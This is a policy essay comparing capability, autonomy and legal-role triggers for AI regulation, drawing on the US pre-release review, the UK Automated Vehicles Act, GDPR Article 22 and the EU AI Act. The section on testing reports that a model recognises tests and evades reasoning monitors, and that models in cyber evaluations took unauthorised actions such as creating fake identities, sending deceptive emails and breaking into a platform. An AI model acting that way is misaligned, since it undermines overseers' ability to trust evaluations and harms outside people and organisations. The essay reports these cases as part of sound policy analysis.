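Outsiders have learned most of what they know from people briefed on those meetings. These people told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it, and limit employees' access. Officials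 asked for models close to release instead of early versions.

If these accounts are right, the framework departs somewhat from the order's test. "Closed" describes how a company distributes a model, so an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, falls outside the framework even if it is just as good at hacking. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that a scheme built on cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese open models. That is fair, but American companies release open models too, and testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall one after thousands of people have copied it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

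Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing possible "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework.

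Keeping a capability test secret makes it harder to game, since developers cannot train a model to fail questions they have not seen. A detailed public benchmark might also show attackers which tasks a model is good at.

The drawback is that developers get little notice. They want to know early whether a model in training is likely to qualify, since the answer affects launch dates and promises to customers. The order lets them ask, but Semafor reported that companies that officials did not brief may not volunteer for a process they know so little about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some smaller companies also worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

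The government could keep the test questions secret but publish the threshold. Driving examiners similarly tell learners which skills the test covers but not the route. Commerce could publish a new export control category once it has worked out which technical features concern it, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then have a rough idea of whether the rules covered their models, and outsiders could check whether officials treated similar models alike.

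How much notice developers deserve also depends on whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that it is not, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, also used the phrase "de facto licensing". In a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied giving approvals for releases. OpenAI's experience supports the critics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and restricted it at the government's request. OpenAI launched it more widely only after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" in July.

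### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies were using capability thresholds before the US government was. In their safety frameworks, they generally promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will put certain protections in place before going further. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, which concerns new routes to such harm, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have written similar policies.

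A company can apply safeguards before it is certain that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. A legislature could copy this approach by requiring safeguards unless a developer can show that its model lacks the ability, so uncertain test results would count against the developer.

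These policies now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they set their capability thresholds, and follow the framework. A company's own tests therefore help determine what it must do, but the company also sets the thresholds and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November the organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety cited that decision against the company.

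Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based that judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

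The independent evaluator METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

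Acting on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which is valuable if abilities arrive quickly. But a threshold based on expectations is much harder to write into law than one based on tests. An inspector can check a test result by rerunning the test but can't check a forecast that way, and a company could avoid the duty by lowering its forecast. METR had already concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. That disagreement arose after Anthropic had let an outside evaluator see its internal data, which suggests that regulators would need similar access before they could rely on such a threshold.

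### Whether tests can measure capability

A test score depends on both the model and the setup it runs in. ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI systems reason in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

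If a law covered every model that scored above 75% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup, it would cover Fable 5.2 and exempt Astra, even though Astra can score 100% with better equipment. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but a hacking test would have the same problem. The 100% score is the better measure of Astra's capability, so a regulator would have to look for the best setup for every model. The developer usually knows most about that, and under this law it would have a reason not to share what it knows.

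Tests also become obsolete. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Eight months later, one model had scored 100%, so the test could not measure how much that model's successors improved. An agency that fixes its threshold by law would need to replace the underlying test about that often.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model writes one working attack, the tester knows it can. If it fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming independent attempts). At that rate, an attacker who ran the model 1,000 times would expect about 30 successes. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts, but someone has to decide how many failures are enough, and a criminal with a large budget may try more often than the tester did.

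Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical document published with the model, reported more signs that it recognised tests than earlier models had shown, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and these results don't show that Astra hid any hacking skill, but they do make a low score less reassuring. Keeping the questions secret would not help much, because a model can notice that a situation looks artificial without having seen the questions before.

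More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests and reveal more of what a model can do, but they can cause harm themselves. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards for an evaluation. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during another cybersecurity evaluation that month.

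Testing is still useful. A positive result is strong evidence of capability, much stronger than a large compute figure, and can justify heavier duties. A negative result supports only a provisional exemption, which a regulator should revisit when someone finds a better setup or builds new tools for the model.

### Banning systems by their precursors

Some legislators want to use capability to decide which systems may exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

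Nobody can safely test for superintelligence by building one and measuring it, so a ban has to apply earlier, when precursor traits appear. But a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning may also appear in ordinary products. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, made this objection in a November 2026 headline, which said the ban "would criminalize today's AI".

Whether that is a flaw depends partly on the bill's aim. If the bill is meant to stop only superintelligence, a trait shared by current coding assistants is too broad. But Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced development, so they may intend to cover today's leading models. The objection is stronger against the penalties. If cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties, as Heim and Koessler argue, the traits that trigger an outright ban need to be very precise.

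In November Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. This ban would also be hard to word. If METR is right that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a ban on AI that contributes to better AI would cover work the company already does every day. Drafters could limit the ban to systems that do the research without human direction, but they would then be regulating autonomy.

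## The case for autonomy

Drafters who limit a rule to systems that work without human direction assume that the missing human makes harm more likely. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent makes 1,000 payments a day and sends 0.5% of them to the wrong account, so five go astray. If a clerk approves each payment first and catches 80% of the mistakes, only one does:

errors that take effect = number of acts × error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

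With no reviewer, the last factor is 1, and the company learns of a mistake when a supplier complains. The agent is equally capable with or without a reviewer. Supporters of an autonomy trigger would impose duties when no reviewer approves the agent's actions.

Approval matters more in long tasks, because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and it doesn't correct them. Someone who checks the work after ten steps can stop an early mistake from spoiling the other forty.

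The other half of the argument is about responsibility. The employer can ask the clerk why they approved a wrong payment, but if the agent pays without asking, no person chose that payment. The finance director only chose to use the agent, and a developer only built it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains why this is a problem for negligence law. An injured person generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, but an agent that chooses how to reach a goal can do things that neither its user nor its developer foresaw.

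An autonomy trigger covers the unattended agent (system D in the opening examples) even before anyone has given it work with legal consequences. But it offers little protection against someone who asks the question-answering model (B) for help with a cyberattack.

### Three scales

Almost every system has some autonomy, so a law based on autonomy has to specify how much is enough for it to apply. Carmakers use the levels in an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes levels for AI agents based on the user's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general.

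| Level | SAE: who drives | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does everything | (no such level) | Nothing |
| 1 | The car helps with one function | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent | A single task |
| 2 | The car combines functions; the driver stays engaged | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over |
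| 3 | The car drives in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take over | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car needs no driver in some conditions | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | All tasks in some circumstances |
| 5 | The car needs no driver anywhere | Observer: can watch or switch the agent off | All tasks, without oversight |

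The SAE levels measure how a driver and a car divide the work of driving. A level belongs to the feature in use, so a car drops to level 0 when its owner switches everything off. The level also depends on the role the designers intended for the driver. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. The standard excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts without anyone's approval but only for a moment.

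Feng and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by how far its designers intend it to operate without its user. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. They vary only the agent's design, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. In the operator version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. In the approver version, the agent picks the datasets and comes back to the user only for things like a missing password. In the observer version, it delivers a finished report. The example supports their central claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

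A developer can always make a capable agent less autonomous by having it ask more questions. Making a weak agent more autonomous by removing the questions is just as easy, but the agent will then fail at anything complicated. The second change is the worrying one for lawmakers, because a company can make it by changing a setting, and no capability test would detect it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction, so their autonomy scale partly measures capability. They separately score an agent's power to affect the world, which they call "efficacy". This score combines the size of the agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that carries out trades worth millions.

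The shopping agent (C), which pays with its user's card without asking for confirmation, gets similar scores on both agent scales until its developer changes the design:

| Version of the shopping agent | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by itself and returns to the user only when stuck, for instance at a login screen | 4 (approver) | 4 |
| Pays by itself; the user can only watch or switch it off | 5 (observer) | 4, or 5 if it can handle any purchase |
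| Asks for a yes before every payment | 4 (approver) | 3 |

Suppose a statute covered agents at "level 4 and above". On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a developer could avoid the statute by adding a confirmation button. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the statute would cover both the agent with the button and one that spends everything on a user's card without asking, stopping only when it lacks a password. The difference between those two agents would matter a great deal to the cardholder. A legislature would do better to name the act that needs approval, such as a payment, than to borrow a level from either scale.

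Testing an agent's autonomy level is also difficult. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks, first without help and then with increasing help from a user, and assigning its level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. An agent that acts alone and gets everything wrong would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though it is designed to work without a user. A regulator who used this test would classify some of the most dangerous unsupervised agents as supervised.

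They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or setting changed. This fits the idea that autonomy is a property of a deployment, but companies that add tools every week would spend a lot of time renewing certificates.

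High autonomy doesn't always mean high risk. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background but has access only to a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool for companies that uses the same five levels (it is unrelated to the robot permit scheme of the same name). The tool puts every level 5 agent in the highest risk tier, which would include the calculator agent. It also scores eleven other features, such as whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and a top score on any of them puts the agent in the same tier. So an agent that asks before every step can still be high-risk if it handles irreversible transactions.

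### Self-driving cars in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most detailed attempt to make legal responsibility depend on autonomy. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act uses autonomy to determine who is responsible for the driving, but it also requires capability. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions its makers intend.

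Suppose an authorised car is driving itself, and the woman in the driver's seat is reading her email when it runs a red light. She is the "user-in-charge", and under section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 she commits no offence by the way the car drives. But if she ignores a "transition demand", the car's warning that she must take control by a deadline, she can be guilty of offences after the deadline, unless the car doesn't meet the requirement to deal safely with a driver who fails to respond. She remains liable for unpaid tolls, and for bad parking if she chooses to leave the car. Her immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can't be drunk while the car drives her home.

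Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the self-driving test. Interface describes this as a shift of criminal liability from the occupant to the company. But the Act works largely through regulation. A single traffic infraction gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which could take every car of that type off the road. For civil claims, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victim first. According to Interface, the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim needn't wait while companies dispute whether their software was at fault.

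Nobody has yet tested most of this on the road. The UK government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reported in June that officials were still consulting on it. The government plans to have the full regulations in place from the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026.

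London's first paid robotaxi service did not use that scheme. Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars that Transport for London had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that under this licence a driver must sit behind the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible, even while the software drives. The cars therefore don't travel "autonomously" in the sense of the 2024 Act. If Wayve removed the driver and obtained a permit, the same software could drive the same streets, but someone else would be legally responsible for how it drove.

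Permits also let officials consider where a vehicle will operate. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. The national government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in London.

### Decisions "solely" by machine

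European data protection law has used an autonomy trigger since a 1995 directive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the rule. It restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Unlike the EU AI Act, the GDPR also applies to software that is not AI, so it can cover the simple lending formula (A) even if the lender's staff wrote it by hand.

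The word "solely" seemed to make the rule easy to avoid. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, which banks use to decide on loans. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only general information, and argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If SCHUFA had been right, the rule could have applied to neither the bank, whose decision involved a human, nor SCHUFA, which made no decision.

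The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling moved the test from who formally decides to what determines the outcome in practice. The court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that overrules one score in five can't be sure whether its scores count as automated decisions.

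The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22 but written the court's concern into the statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies can make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the result, but tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed relaxing the EU rule, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Both changes ease the duties on automated decisions but keep the legal distinction between automated and human ones.

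### Weapons that choose their targets

Military policy keys mainly on autonomy. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. A missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and needs no such review, however sophisticated its guidance.

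The directive also exempts some weapons that clearly meet the definition. A ship's defensive gun may fire at incoming missiles by itself if an operator supervises it, because a sailor could not approve each shot quickly enough. This exemption is hard to explain if autonomy is dangerous in itself, but it makes sense if the drafters used autonomy as a proxy for risk and judged the risk lower for a supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people.

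Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but have not adopted a treaty. A group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement, but countries disagree about whether it should be binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Why the EU has no category for agents

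The EU AI Act gives autonomy a much smaller part. A system needs some autonomy to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but almost any amount is enough. Autonomy is also among the factors for designating general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the European Commission says in its published answers that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Providers of models with systemic risk must also consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage that risk.

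A practical reason the Commission gives for treating agents under the existing categories is that people use the term "AI agent" for different things and the boundary between agents and other AI is still moving. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reach a similar view of the research literature and note that even the leading developers emphasise different features. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a model directing its own processes and tools.

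Under the Act, an agent that sorts job applications is subject to the high-risk duties because of what it does, and the Commission thinks human involvement does not change its high-risk status. An agent that books holidays for a thousand customers overnight without human approval may be subject to hardly any duties. It must not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it may have to disclose that it is AI, but the lack of approval adds no further duty. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety.

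Legislators can write an autonomy rule without defining vague words like "robot" or "agent". The British drafters did so by describing who controls a moving car and who is watching. A rule for software could similarly test, for example, whether a payment leaves an account before a person has seen the amount and the recipient. But it would need a separate test for each kind of act, and agents perform far more kinds of act than cars do.

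### Liability that follows control

Interface would apply the principle of the British Act to AI agents in general. Its five levels are based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. The user would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels. As the user loses control, liability would move to the developers, including the firm behind the model and those that built the agent around it. Courts would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that an injured person wouldn't have to work out which of them caused the failure.

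The brief's summary starts the shift at level 3, but its main text leaves responsibility with the user at level 3 and starts the shift at level 4. For level 5, Interface suggests that strict liability might be appropriate. A developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, much as a dog owner may have to pay for a bite.

This scheme is attractive because it puts pressure on the people who can change the design. A user can't rewrite the software, but a developer facing strict liability at level 5 has a reason to add spending limits, logs and approval steps. Interface also recognises a moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, a user could escape responsibility by choosing the most reckless agent on the market and not supervising it. Interface would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and for whatever oversight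 they can exercise.

The comparison with cars is weakest here, because nobody authorises AI agents. The British government will have assessed a car before its owner is allowed to stop watching the road, so the owner can reasonably trust it. A small business that picks an AI agent from a website has only the seller's word that it is safe to run unsupervised, and it is hard to say what a careful choice would involve.

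### Approvers who approve everything

A company can escape most autonomy rules by having a person approve the system's actions, even if that person just rubber-stamps them. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs only a simple click from a user to do the same. They argue that the two carry similar risks, even though the second has a lower autonomy level. The click may even leave the user worse off, because the developer can then blame them for a harm they had no real chance to prevent.

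Experiments support this objection. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put students in a simulated cockpit and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to warn them about, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were fully reliable.

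Professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
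| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected, and the reviewers also changed some correct suggestions to wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 28 times out of 40, or 70% of the time. By the percentages in the table, review by the inexperienced radiologists lowered that to about 62%, and review by the very experienced ones raised it only to about 71%.

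The researchers chose that error rate, and 30% is high for a commercial product. Reading a mammogram is also harder than checking an account number against an invoice. But a lower error rate might not help, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. If the clerk in the payments example caught only a fifth of the errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did, four wrong payments a day would go out instead of one.

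Defenders of autonomy triggers reply that the law can demand meaningful review. In 2018 guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

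There is some evidence that better conditions help. In a later experiment (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before accepting an answer, such as by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants satisfied staff will be tempted to remove them.

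Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) is more pessimistic. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty software. This is a serious problem for rules that specify only the reviewer's qualifications. A radiologist with years of training and full authority to disagree meets every condition in the 2018 guidance, yet even very experienced radiologists failed to catch more than half of the wrong suggestions.

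A stricter rule would measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed. The rule could similarly require companies to slip known errors into their approval queues and report how many their staff stopped. If the staff missed most of the errors, the law would treat the system as unsupervised and apply the heavier duties.

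Companies remove proper review because it is expensive. Checking 1,000 payments a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, the work of at least four full-time clerks. A company facing the stricter rule would probably keep human approval for large payments and new recipients, and accept the duties that apply to autonomous systems for the rest. It would then have to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not reliably recognise them.

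## The case for legal role: systems that decide about people

Someone has to list the actions that count as consequential, and supporters of rules based on legal role want legislators to do it. They would begin with what a system decides about people and how much a wrong decision harms them. If a benefits office uses a crude formula to review 100,000 renewals a year, and the formula wrongly stops payment in 1% of cases, a thousand households lose money they are entitled to. A brilliant model that writes poetry may write a bad poem half the time without leaving anyone worse off.

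A better model would make fewer mistakes at the benefits office, but even with an error rate of 0.2%, 200 households would still lose their payments. A national agency that used the same model for 10 million renewals would wrongly cut off 20,000. Capability affects how often the decisions are wrong, but the number of decisions and the damage from each mistake depend on the job.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In one of their examples, about phishing, someone asks a model to write an email telling staff to open an attachment. The request looks the same whether it comes from a personnel department or a criminal, because the malicious part is in the attachment. They conclude that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, so most defences belong there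 too, such as in software that scans incoming email.

The argument for legal role fits decisions about people very well, since a risk score does no harm until someone acts on it. It fits hacking less well, because a model that can write working attacks adds to the danger whatever use its developer sells it for.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the California report on frontier AI. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

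That supports role triggers indirectly, though it doesn't propose them. If organisations largely determine what AI does to people, a regulator may learn more by inspecting the benefits office than by testing its model. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Many decisions about people are hard to verify. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan, so a model's high scores on tests with known answers are weak evidence of how well it makes that decision.

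### How the EU classifies a system as high-risk

The EU AI Act contains the most elaborate role test in force, although its main duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the test. Software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and can then qualify as high-risk in either of two ways.

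Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Those laws must also require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that only shortens waiting times does not.

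Article 6(2) deals mainly with decisions about people. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the article only if its provider intends it for a specific use the annex lists, such as selecting job applicants or evaluating a person's creditworthiness.

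Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, on the reasoning that they typically do not "materially influence" a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, and its draft gives examples of systems that do and do not qualify.

| Exemption | What qualifies | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the assessor |
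| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing a person's solution with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

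A system loses all four exemptions if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, work or economic situation. In one example from the European Commission, an employer uses software to find inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. That use might qualify for the third exemption, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so it profiles them and stays high-risk.

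The draft is also meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into modules that each perform a procedural task. If the modules' combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone, the modules count as one system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. A provider that claims one must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it in advance.

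### The lending formula

The lender uses the simple lending formula (system A) to refuse loans without human review. Suppose the lender produced the formula by machine learning from records of past loans, so that it meets the definition of an AI system. The formula is used to evaluate whether people are likely to repay, a use listed in point 5(b) of Annex III. None of the exemptions fits, because the formula's output decides the loan application. The profiling rule would also rule out any exemption, since the formula uses personal data to predict people's financial behaviour. The formula is therefore high-risk, and the lender has the duties of both provider and deployer.

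The same formula can fall outside the category if the lender gives it a slightly different job. According to the draft, it would not be high-risk if the lender used it only for:

- loans to companies;
- special loans such as those for leisure or travel, which the Commission does not count as an essential service;
- setting interest rates, without assessing anyone's creditworthiness in the same process;
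- detecting fraud, such as forged payslips.

Most of these exclusions follow from the aim of protecting people's access to essential services. The exclusion for pricing is harder to defend, because a very high interest rate can keep someone from borrowing just as a refusal would.

The Act's definition of an AI system also weakens the role test. A lender whose staff chose its weights by hand would fall outside the Act, even if another lender's AI system used the same weights. A rule based purely on role would treat both lenders alike.

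### Why a human reviewer changes nothing

If the lender hired clerks to approve every refusal, its decisions could fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only "solely" automated ones, but the formula would stay high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission writes in its draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The category depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which adding a reviewer does not change.

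The draft's one qualification is that a provider may cite human involvement as evidence that its system does only procedural, preparatory or finishing work. The clerks' involvement would not support that claim for this lender, because its formula still evaluates each applicant before the clerks see the case.

The experiments on automation bias support the Commission's approach because they suggest that many people would be unprotected if legal duties applied only to systems without a human reviewer.

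A drawback of classifying systems by legal role is that a lender whose reviewers catch nearly every mistake gets the same classification as one whose reviewers catch none. Both must provide for human oversight, but the first gets no relief for doing it well. Legislators could reward good review with lighter duties, such as less frequent reporting, without changing the classification.

The Commission's view is not yet settled. It published draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline of 2 February. It does not appear to have issued a final version, and *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting one. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

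### The duties move to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems, such as the lending formula, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

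The main reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. National authorities were also set up late. The European Parliament and Council concluded in the new regulation's recitals that these delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

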